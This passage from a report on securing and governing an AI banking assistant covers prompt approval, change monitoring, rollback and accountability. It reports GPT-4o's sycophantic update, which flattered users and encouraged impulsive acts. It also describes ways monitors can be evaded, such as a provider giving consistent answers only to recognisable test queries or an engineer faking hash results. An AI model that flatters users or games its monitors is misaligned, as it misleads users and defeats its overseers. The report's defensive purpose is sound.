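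xAI's account may also be incomplete. eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4* reports that an update Musk announced on 4 July had added instructions to the system prompt, and NPR reports that xAI removed a directive on 8 July. The statement blames only the old instructions, so it is unclear how much the newer ones contributed.

### What published prompts prove

After the May incident, xAI published its prompts in a public repository called grok-prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison compared the July statement with the published prompts and didn't find the line about offending people anywhere in their history. He notes that xAI updates the repository by hand and recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even that might have missed the July instructions, because a program that publishes the prompt file won't include text that other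 code adds later.

When a company publishes the prompt it says it uses, outsiders can object to it and see when the published text changes, but they can't tell whether the model received that text and nothing else. Asking the chatbot doesn't settle this either. Willison discusses a screenshot in which Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, appears to print its instructions, but he notes that the model may have found the ordinary version's prompt through a search.

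### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI approved and withdrew

A company can follow its approval process and still release a change it has to withdraw. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what the approvers knew.

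OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The approvers had to choose between the test results and the experts' impressions. They released the update because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

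The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests count the same ratings. A model that had learned to please people in the short term was therefore likely to do well. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The testers' unease was the main evidence against the update, and the approvers gave it too little weight.

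OpenAI also says the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An approver who reviewed each change separately could have judged every one correctly and still missed the problem in the combined update.

This release would have passed every integrity control because, like CrowdStrike's faulty update, it was authorised. It also wasn't secret in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, because the people responsible for the model knew about the change. OpenAI does concede that it didn't announce the update proactively and put too little detail in its release notes.

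OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. The bank could adopt a modest version of this. If a tester objected to a high-risk change, the release would wait until the accountable person had answered the objection in writing. Some objections would be wrong and delay the release by a few days, but the bank would have a record of who overruled whom and why.

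OpenAI first edited the system prompt late on Sunday night, which reduced the harm while it prepared to restore the old model. The restoration began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Editing a prompt is useful in an emergency because it is easy to do, so the bank needs a fast way to approve such edits. Two people on duty, from different teams, could approve an edit for 24 hours, after which it would need normal approval.

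### When AI agents write most of the changes

All of this depends on approvers having time to read the changes, but AI agents can write changes faster than people can review them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer by using AI tools. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

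Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these percentages to an initial 100 pull requests, so its counts are approximate.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
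|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. AI review programs did much of the extra work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

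Reviewers probably read the extra changes less carefully than the earlier ones, since otherwise they would likely have commented on more of them. The data doesn't quite show that the second approver no longer reads what they sign, because a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add. The main cause seems to be the volume of changes rather than AI authorship. After June 2025, a developer's AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as their other ones in the same month, once the researchers allowed for size.

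This did the company no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The measures are even less informative about integrity, because people don't undo malicious changes they haven't noticed. The study also covers only code, at one company that had embraced AI and placed no limit on its use. Prompts are shorter and easier to read than code, though an agent can also produce many more of them.

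Agents weaken two-person approval in another way. Normally the engineer who wrote a change and the colleague who approved it both know what it contains, but if an agent wrote it, the engineer who asked for it may not have read it, and the colleague may be the only person who has. The bank should treat that engineer as the author and require them to sign that they have read the change. No agent should hold an approval key. An AI reviewer can point out problems, but its review shouldn't replace a person's signature, particularly if the same model wrote the change and may make the same mistake twice.

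### Fewer approvals or more

Extra approvers help most when the problem is obvious to anyone who looks. A colleague who had glanced at Grok's February instruction would probably have questioned it. Requiring a second approver can also stop an attacker who has taken over one engineer's account, because even someone who reads the change quickly may ask why it exists.

Approvers need time to catch subtle problems. A risk officer with five hours a week for approvals can spend half an hour on each of ten changes, but only five minutes on each of 60. If a careful approver catches 80 per cent of bad changes and a hurried one catches 20 per cent, three hurried approvers working independently would miss 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 20 per cent for one careful approver. It would take eight hurried approvers to do better than the careful one. Real approvers would probably do worse than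 this, because each may assume that the others have read the change properly. More approvers wouldn't have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update either, if they had trusted the same A/B test.

The bank should therefore require a second person to approve every change, but ask other teams to approve only the high-risk ones. If agents propose more high-risk changes than the approvers can read in a week, the rest should wait. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to set targets for how much and how deeply people review, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. They didn't test whether fewer approvals would lead to closer reading, so that part of the argument depends on the arithmetic and a plausible interpretation of their data.

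The bank can test whether its approvers read what they sign. Twice a month, the accountable person could add a deliberately bad change to the queue, such as one that drops the date-of-birth question, with the deployment gate set to block it even if it is approved. If the approvers sign eight of the 24 test changes in a year, they are missing a third of them, and the bank should send them fewer changes before it requires an additional signature.

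## Detecting unapproved changes and responding to them

Approval rules don't stop someone who finds a way around them, so the bank also needs to monitor the assistant for changes. The bank needs to compare both the running assistant's files and its answers with those of the approved version, because each comparison detects changes that the other misses.

### Comparing files and comparing answers

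The first kind of monitor hashes each component and compares the result with the release manifest. It detects any change to a listed file, even one too small to affect the model's answers. It misses changes to files that the manifest leaves out, and faults that don't alter a file, such as a failing processor. No single team holds all the data this monitor needs, because the components are divided among the three teams and internal audit keeps the manifest.

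The second kind sends a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and checks whether the answers change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe one such program, Stability Monitor, in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. It sends 800 short requests, turns each answer into a list of numbers, and measures the distance between the new answers and an earlier set. Because answers vary even when the model stays the same, the program then mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and measures the distance for each split. If random splits rarely produce a distance as large as the original one, the answers have probably changed by more than their normal variation.

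Leshin and colleagues tested the program by altering a model they ran themselves. The program detected changes to the model family, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly run, but it took 18 runs to detect a reduction in the randomness setting from 0.7 to 0.6. A hash check would have caught that edit immediately, because the settings file would no longer match. In December 2025, the program flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail that a hash check would have missed. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, which would not have changed any model file.

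The bank again needs all three teams to interpret a change in the answers. The product team knows what a good answer looks like, the governance team knows what the assistant must refuse, and the platform team's logs show which server produced each answer. Without those logs, the bank can tell from the monitor that the answers changed, but not which server produced the changed ones.

Fixed questions will also miss a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. Some tests avoid this problem by detecting changes to the model's weights instead of its behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record its scores for the most likely next tokens. Fine-tuning usually shifts all of a model's weights, so these scores change even if the training had nothing to do with that letter. The method can detect a single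 step of fine-tuning, and running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Few hosting services reveal the scores, but the bank runs its own model and can read them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that reveal only text. The method looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost tied. With randomness at its minimum, the unaltered model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the near-tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. When one model had a single step of fine-tuning and the other had none, the method scored the altered model higher about 87 per cent of the time. The models tested were small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

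The 2025 study found adapters much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning, and hashing the weights misses them too. The bank's monitor should therefore list every file the server has loaded and raise an alert for any that isn't in the manifest.

A company that rents its model can use these tests to detect a change, but it needs the provider's help to learn what changed. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 hosted models for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 hosted models in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes: the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

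### One alert in 10,951

Suppose the bank's assistant has 30 authorised changes a day, most of them minor, such as new documents in the index or extra servers for a busy hour. A hash monitor that raised an alert for each change would produce 10,950 alerts a year. If somebody also made one unauthorised change that year, only one of the 10,951 alerts would matter.

Investigating all of a year's alerts at 15 minutes each would take 2,738 hours, more than one employee works in a year. An employee who could spend 20 hours a week on alerts would investigate 80 of the roughly 210 that arrive. If they chose at random, they would have a 38 per cent chance of looking at the one that mattered, even though the monitor had detected it correctly.

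Axelsson (1999) identified this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, because attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags harmless events. According to a survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), this is still a main cause of alert fatigue. One of the survey's measures of fatigue is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which would be 62 per cent in the bank's case.

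The bank can remove most of the harmless alerts by having a program try to match each change to an approval. If the program finds a match for 98 per cent of authorised changes, 219 harmless alerts remain, and one alert in 220 matters. Investigating the remaining alerts takes about an hour a week.

This works only if the product and governance teams share their change records with the platform team, which runs the monitor. In the table, the product team makes 20 of the 30 daily changes, the platform team 7 and governance 3.

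| Change records the monitor can read | Harmless alerts a year | Alerts that matter | Hours to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,950 | 1 in 10,951 | 2,738 |
| Platform and governance | 7,373 | 1 in 7,374 | 1,843 |
| Platform and product | 1,292 | 1 in 1,293 | 323 |
| All three | 219 | 1 in 220 | 55 |

The product team may not want to share records that mention customers or unreleased features. It doesn't have to, because the monitor needs only the component's name, the new hash, the time and the approval number.

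The program should match changes by hash. If it accepted any change made during an approved maintenance period, an attacker could wait for the next period and make an edit without triggering an alert.

Question-based monitors also produce false alarms. An hourly test with the usual 5 per cent threshold would raise about 438 a year even if nothing changed. Stability Monitor therefore adds up evidence over several runs before it reports a change, which is probably why the small randomness edit took 18 hours to detect. The bank also has to record new reference answers after each approved change that affects them, or the monitor will keep reporting the change.

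### Six faults at Anthropic

Two engineering reports from Anthropic show how hard it can be to trace a change in behaviour to its cause, though neither is about tampering. The first describes infrastructure faults, and the second describes authorised product changes, one of which contained a bug.

| Fault | Layer | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 |
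| Stray characters in answers | Server configuration | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token sometimes dropped | Compiler | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | Product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning lost | Product code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Answers too short | System prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

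Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first three. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late that month. At first, the routing fault sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

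By then, two more faults had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic says its tests didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing fault would have been hard to find with any fixed set of questions, because only about 0.8 per cent of them would have reached a wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a test with all its questions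 in one conversation would usually have missed the fault.

The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the servers customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before deployment.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, covers the other three faults, all in its coding tool. The company could immediately rule out the servers that run the model, but the search still took weeks. The first fault was a deliberate change that lowered the tool's default level of reasoning to make it faster, which the company reversed after users objected. The second change was meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it discard reasoning at every later step. The third was a new system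 prompt instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the tool. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests during the investigation showed a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

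The company now plans to have more employees use the public version, run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. It also measures the effect of individual lines in the prompt by removing them one at a time.

A search like this doesn't always find one main cause. When OpenAI investigated a possible decline in Codex, its coding tool, it found several small faults and some gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

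A monitor that checks for approvals would probably not have flagged any of Anthropic's six faults, because the company's own staff made the changes. But the records it relies on could have shortened the search for the causes. Anthropic says it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. A single list of every team's changes, sorted by time, would have shown that the 29 August change and the jump in complaints happened close together. The bank needs the same list to cut its alerts from 10,950 to 219, so the product and governance teams have two reasons to contribute to it.

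### Restoring another team's component

NIST's integrity control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, requires an organisation to detect unauthorised changes and act on them. The organisation decides what to check and how to respond, and an enhancement for high-impact systems also has it decide whom to notify automatically. Because the bank's three teams own different parts of the assistant, they have to agree on these choices before the first alert.

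At the bank, each alert goes to the central security desk and to the component owner's on-duty engineer. The desk has 15 minutes to look for an approval that contains the new hash. The owner can help find it, but saying "that was us, it's fine" does not count as an approval.

If a change has no approval, the security desk may restore the component without waiting for its owner to agree. The accountable person grants this power in advance, and only for returning the assistant to its last approved release. The desk can't write new text or choose an older release, because either would let one person on the desk change the prompt alone. Within the same limits, a platform engineer can restore the prompt at night when no product engineer is on duty. An owner who disagrees can appeal to the accountable person afterwards.

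Restoring the approved version will sometimes do harm. If overdraft fees went up this morning and a product engineer corrected the prompt without approval, restoring the approved prompt would bring back the wrong fee. The desk should still restore it, because nobody but the engineer has checked the new text, and should turn off answers about fees until the correction is approved. The engineer can resubmit the correction through the bank's emergency approval, which needs only two people.

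Before restoring anything, the desk saves the changed file, its hash, the login records and the time of the last check that found a match. The change must have happened between that check and the alert, so the bank has to review at most about an hour of conversations if checks run hourly, but possibly a whole day's if they run nightly. If the weights have changed, the desk should take the server out of service but leave it running, because a restart would erase the copy in memory. The desk puts the evidence in storage that nobody can overwrite, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend for training data.

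Restoring a component doesn't undo what the assistant did while the component was altered. If a stranger used the altered prompt to freeze somebody's card, the card is still frozen, so the desk also needs a record of every tool call the assistant made. The teams should decide beforehand who may read customers' conversations during an incident, because otherwise arguments about privacy will delay the review of the evidence.

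The desk tells governance within an hour if the change affects the weights, the serving settings, the filter, the tools or the rules in the prompt. Changes to everyday wording can wait for a weekly summary. If the component came from a supplier, the supplier should hear the same day. The bank should contact affected customers as soon as it knows who they are, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

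LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the Claude Code problems, and argues that developers need information during an incident. LeadDev calls the decline silent, which isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic says it explained the lower default to users inside the product. But users got no such explanation for the bug.

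Early notices can also be wrong or incomplete. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) described the routing fault as resolved. In the later report, Anthropic said only that it had finished installing the fix on its own platform by 16 September. The bank's first notice should therefore describe what customers may have noticed and since when, and distinguish releasing a fix from having it installed on every server.

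### Planting a harmless change

The bank can test its detection and response by making an unapproved change on purpose. The accountable person asks an internal auditor to raise the maximum answer length on one server from 800 tokens to 801. Customers won't notice, but the settings file will no longer match its hash. Nobody else knows about the drill, and the auditor reverses the change after 24 hours if no one has found it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for training-data filters, in which a developer plants malicious samples that the filters should catch.

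The auditor records the time of each step. In this invented drill, the monitor runs every hour.

| Step | Time | Minutes since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor plants the change | 10:00 | – |
| Monitor raises an alert | 10:40 | 40 |
| Security desk responds | 10:55 | 15 |
| Desk establishes that no approval exists | 13:10 | 135 |
| Desk restores the approved settings | 13:20 | 10 |
| Desk tells governance | 15:00 | 100 |

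Restoring the settings took 200 minutes, and the desk spent 135 of them trying to find out whether anyone had approved the change. Running the monitor every ten minutes would have saved at least 30 minutes. Letting the desk search the approval records itself might save two hours. The desk knew by 13:10 that the change was unapproved, but it didn't tell governance within the one-hour deadline.

A few successful drills don't prove much. If the bank missed a quarter of all planted changes, it would still have a 32 per cent chance of catching four out of four. The chance of catching 12 out of 12 would be only 3 per cent, so the bank should run a drill every month, on different components and at different hours. Monthly drills also give people a reason to take alerts seriously, because about one alert in 18 would then need action instead of one in 220.

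### When the monitored team runs the monitor

Having the platform team, which already runs the servers, run the hash monitor too would let a platform engineer hide a change by switching the monitor off, editing its program or making it report the expected hash.

The bank can deal with the first two fairly easily. The monitor sends each result to a log that internal audit controls, and a missing result raises an alert, as a mismatch does. The manifest covers the monitor's program, so the platform team can't change the program without the other two teams' signatures.

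False reports are harder to prevent. Internal audit could send the monitor a new random number each time and ask for the hash of that number and the weights together, so that an engineer couldn't reuse an earlier answer. But an engineer who had kept a copy of the approved weights could compute the correct hash from the copy while the server ran something else. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run such checks through a channel that the hardware enforces, which not every chip supports.

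An easier safeguard is to have another team run the test questions, since this requires no access to the servers. The product team could send them from ordinary customer accounts, and the results would go to internal audit as well. The questions have to look like real ones because a provider could recognise monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those, as Chauvin and colleagues warn in their 2025 study. A request for one token in reply to the letter "x" is easy to recognise. The product team can hide its test questions among customers' everyday questions about fees and opening hours, and replace some of the test questions every month.

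## Assigning accountability across the teams

When the product engineer told the assistant to skip the date-of-birth question, the bank had no accountable person. No single person could have ordered the check that would have caught the edit, and nobody had to explain the harm afterwards. The bank now has an accountable person, who signs the layout that lists who may approve each part, decides in advance how to respond to a failed check, and arranges the drills.

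### Three true denials

Suppose a stranger uses the edit to freeze the card of a customer who is abroad, and the board asks who was at fault. The engineer says that customers had complained and the admin page accepted the change. The platform team says it served the approved weights. The governance team says nobody showed it the new prompt. All three answers are true, but the board still doesn't know who should have prevented the edit.

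Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise.

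Computers make the problem worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. They are the problem of many hands, treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service. At the bank, somebody would probably say that the model had misunderstood the new instruction. Even if it had, the engineer could have asked a colleague to read the instruction first, and the bank could have closed the admin page.

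*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses people make in large organisations. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which may well be true at the bank, since customers were complaining to the whole product team. But if this excuses one engineer, it excuses all the others, and then nobody is responsible. Executives often plead ignorance. Thompson replies that executives can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as they were in a position to know that mistakes of that kind were likely. Such mistakes were likely at the bank because it had an open admin page and three prompt edits a week.

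Even after the bank rejects the bad excuses, the faults seem minor beside the harm to customers. The engineer wrote one careless sentence, and the other teams each left a small gap. Thompson's solution is to make particular people responsible, in advance, for finding weaknesses in the organisation's structure and either fixing them or recommending changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if this isn't done.

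The accountable person answers for letting one engineer change the live prompt alone, and the engineer still answers for the edit. Blaming the accountable person for every sentence an engineer types would be the kind of hierarchical responsibility that Thompson rejected in 1980.

### How a narrow job narrows responsibility

Software engineers divide large systems into modules so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that this habit also narrows what developers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects.

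One interviewee, who built demonstrations of machine translation, accepted that the output could be biased but said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another spent no time on responsible AI because nobody senior had told him to worry about it. A third had to fill in a privacy questionnaire about how his team secured its stored data, but the team didn't know because the IT department handled it. The bank could easily repeat this last mistake if governance asks the product team to certify that nobody can tamper with the prompt's database. The product team may sign without knowing which database administrators have access.

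The interviewees' sense of responsibility could also widen. Some thought harder about harm when they pictured a particular user or worried about their reputation. One team building a body scanner tried it on themselves, and the member who described this said the team's good relationships made it possible to discuss ethical concerns. The bank could try something similar by having platform and product engineers listen to a few calls from customers whose cards a stranger had frozen. However, the interviews were about ethical harm rather than tampering, and they record what people said about responsibility, not whether it changed the quality of their work.

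Accountability is harder to assign when the modules belong to different companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe chains in which each company controls the service it provides and may know little about companies one or two steps away. They conclude that typically no one actor is in overall control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to make one member of such a chain responsible for the whole. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each member contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

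This is a good argument against making the bank answer for everything its model's publisher did. It is weaker against making one person inside the bank accountable, because the bank's chief executive can give that person the missing control, for example by ordering the product team to open its database to the platform team. The chief executive can't order the publisher to open its training records, so for parts from outside, the accountable person can answer only for how the bank chose, checked and monitored them. Neither side has much data to draw on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about how organisations in these chains relate to one another.

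### Four ways to assign accountability

A company can make each team answer for its own component, make a central security or platform team answer for everything, name one accountable person for each AI system with component owners under them, or have a committee sign off. The table entries are judgements about a company like the bank, not measurements.

| Who answers | Authority | Budget | Information | Incentive | Typical failure |
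|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each team for its own part | Over that part only | The team's own | Detailed on its own part, thin on the rest | Keep its own part clean | Nobody checks how the parts fit together |
| A central team | Over every part, if other teams give up control | One central budget | Every file, but little knowledge of each product | Prevent incidents, even if releases slow down | Product teams work around it |
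| One person, with component owners | To stop or restore the whole system | The teams' own, plus a fund for shared checks | Reports from owners and monitors | Avoid both harm and needless delay | The person has the title but not the power |
| A committee | Only when it meets | Usually none | Papers that the teams prepare | Share the blame | Each member assumes another has checked |

Separate accountability is the cheapest arrangement and works well when the parts don't affect one another. The bank began with it by default. But it doesn't solve the incentive problem, because the platform and governance teams would still lose money by taking part in a control that saved the company $40,000 a year.

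A central team has one budget, so it doesn't face that problem. If the bank's 30 AI applications each change their prompt 150 times a year, two full-time reviewers could read all 4,500 changes at half an hour each, so the usual objection that the team would be swamped doesn't hold. Those two people would have more difficulty understanding 30 products well enough to recognise a bad change in any of them.

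A committee that meets once a month would have 12 or 13 of the assistant's prompt changes to review at each meeting, and the average change would wait about two weeks. Reviewing only the high-risk changes would leave about one per meeting, but the average wait would be the same. Committees are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether the assistant should be able to unfreeze cards at all.

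The accountable person faces the company's whole expected loss of $100,000 rather than one team's share, and so has reason to spend $60,000 to prevent it. The person should also be affected by too much caution, so the bank chooses its head of customer service. He receives the complaints when the assistant makes mistakes, and his staff answer the telephones when it is offline. He doesn't manage the platform or governance teams, so the chief executive has to give him written authority to stop the assistant and to order access to any component for checking.

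### The date-of-birth edit under each arrangement

Suppose that the bank has the same nightly hash program in every case, and only the arrangement differs.

| Who answers | Who would notice | Who could stop it | Who would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team for its own part | Probably a customer | The product team | The product team for the edit, and nobody for the missing check |
| A central team | The central team, that night | The central team, by restoring the prompt | The central team, although it didn't write the edit |
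| One person, with component owners | The platform team, that night | The security desk, by restoring the prompt | The product team for the edit, and the head of customer service for the open admin page |
| A committee | A member, at the next meeting, if the edit is on the agenda | The committee, once it has met | The committee as a whole |

The central team and the accountable person would both get the edit reversed within a day. But if the central team takes all the blame, the product team has less reason to be careful with its next edit. With an accountable person and component owners, the product team still has to explain why it changed a rule without asking, and the head of customer service has to explain why the product team was able to do so.

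The platform team would notice the edit that night only because he had already ordered the product team to let the monitor read its database. If he had accepted the job but changed nothing, a customer would probably have noticed first, just as if each team was accountable only for its own part.

The bank should therefore make one person accountable and give a central department the jobs that every application needs, such as running the security desk. A company where one team owns every component can make that team's manager accountable.

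### How Planview moved its prompts

The software company Planview moved prompts from its product teams to a central team, though not to protect the prompts' integrity. According to IT Revolution's *Lessons Learned in Decoupling from Large Language Models* (2024), an AI-assisted summary of a talk by chief technology officer Mik Kersten, Planview had built a demonstration of an AI assistant and wanted to extend it to about a dozen products. The product teams began to write their own prompts for GPT-4.

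Kersten's team then found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 needed very different prompts to reason through Planview's data step by step. If every product team had written prompts for GPT-4, each would have had to rewrite its prompts before the company could change models, which could have taken months. Planview put all its prompts in one repository owned by a central team.

Kersten at first opposed making the data science team responsible for running what it built, asking, "Who wants data scientists on call?" The principal data scientist later proposed centralizing the work after all, with data engineers on call, because coordinating many teams would have slowed development. The owners of the prompts therefore became responsible for responding when something broke.

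IT Revolution reports that Planview supported both models after the move. Kersten estimated that the company had avoided months of rewriting, but the report gives no figures for unauthorised edits, incidents, release times or the time needed to switch models. Planview had set up two ways for the central team to work with the product teams and planned to compare them, but the summary was too early to include a result. The case is evidence that a company can move ownership of its prompts, but it doesn't show whether doing so makes them safer.

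Planview's people accepted a central repository because they expected it to keep development fast, which suggests how the bank might persuade its product team. That team has resisted sharing its database for security reasons, but it might agree more readily if the same change made it easier to replace the model.

### A responsibility chart for the assistant

For each task, a responsibility chart lists the people responsible for doing it, the one person accountable for it, the people consulted before the work goes ahead, and the people informed afterwards. Companies often call this a RACI chart, after the initials of the four roles.

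| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Each team, for its own parts | Head of customer service | Central security | Internal audit |
| Signing the manifest | One signer from each of the three teams | Head of customer service | Central security | Internal audit |
| Verification at release and loading | Platform team | Head of customer service | Product team | Governance team |
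| Approval of high-risk changes | Component owner and every affected team | Head of customer service | Testers | Security desk |
| Monitoring | Platform team for files, product team for test questions | Head of customer service | Governance team | Internal audit |
| Rollback | Security desk | Head of customer service | Nobody | Component owner and governance team |
| Keeping the evidence | Security desk and governance team | Head of internal audit | Legal department | Head of customer service |

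Nobody is consulted about a rollback, and adding the product team to the "consulted" cell would bring back the delay the bank has worked to remove.

The head of internal audit is accountable for the evidence because the head of customer service might have something to hide. This creates a smaller problem, since internal audit can't independently inspect its own storage. An outside auditor should inspect it.

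Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which somebody explains their actions to a forum, such as a board or a regulator, which can question them and impose consequences. Cooper and colleagues break this into who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The chart covers only the first two. The bank could add a rule that the head of customer service must explain himself to the board's risk committee within five working days if an unapproved change reaches customers or the monitor misses a drill. Without such a rule, he might never have to explain anything, even though the chart names him as accountable.

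### Two names, no power and no owner

Charts often mistakenly give a task two accountable people. The bank might list both a product manager and a platform manager for rollback so that neither feels left out. Suppose a manager with sole responsibility responds to 90 per cent of night-time alerts, but two managers who share it respond to only 60 per cent each because they expect the other to act. Both would then ignore 16 per cent of alerts (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10 per cent for one manager. A deputy who takes over after 15 minutes without a reply is safer than a second accountable manager.

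Another error is to make someone accountable who can't block a release. A chart of who is accountable doesn't show whether the release program will stop when that person refuses. The bank can test this by having the head of customer service refuse a routine release without warning. If the release goes out anyway, the chart is wrong, and somebody has to either change the program so that a refusal stops the release or name a person who can block it.

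Charts that list components also tend to omit the interfaces between them. The assistant's card-freezing tool relied on the system prompt to make the assistant ask for a date of birth. The product team owned both, so a chart organised by team would have had no empty cell. But nobody was responsible for making sure the tool could never run unless the assistant had asked, so a change to the prompt could remove the tool's only protection.

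Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison of such systems to a blended soup, in which a bad ingredient is hard to pick out. The assistant's seven components form 21 possible pairs. Most don't matter, so the bank needs to list only the pairs where one component relies on the other to enforce a rule, and assign an owner to each pair.

That owner should first try to remove the dependence. The program behind the card-freezing tool could itself require a matching date of birth, so no change to the prompt could get around that requirement. If this isn't possible, the owner has to test the two parts together whenever either changes.

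The bank also needs records from both sides of each interface. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) notes that people usually lose sight of data when it crosses a boundary, even between two pieces of software in the same company. It proposes recording how data moves through a system and what decisions it leads to. For each card freeze, the security desk's record of tool calls could include the prompt's version and the customer's message. The bank could then tell whether the prompt omitted the question, the model didn't follow the prompt, or the tool acted on a wrong answer.

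### The three lines and the distance they add

Many banks use the three lines model for oversight, which is meant to ensure that nobody makes the final judgment on their own work. The operating teams do the work and run their own checks. A risk function sets limits and challenges the operating teams' decisions. Internal audit examines both and reports to the board.

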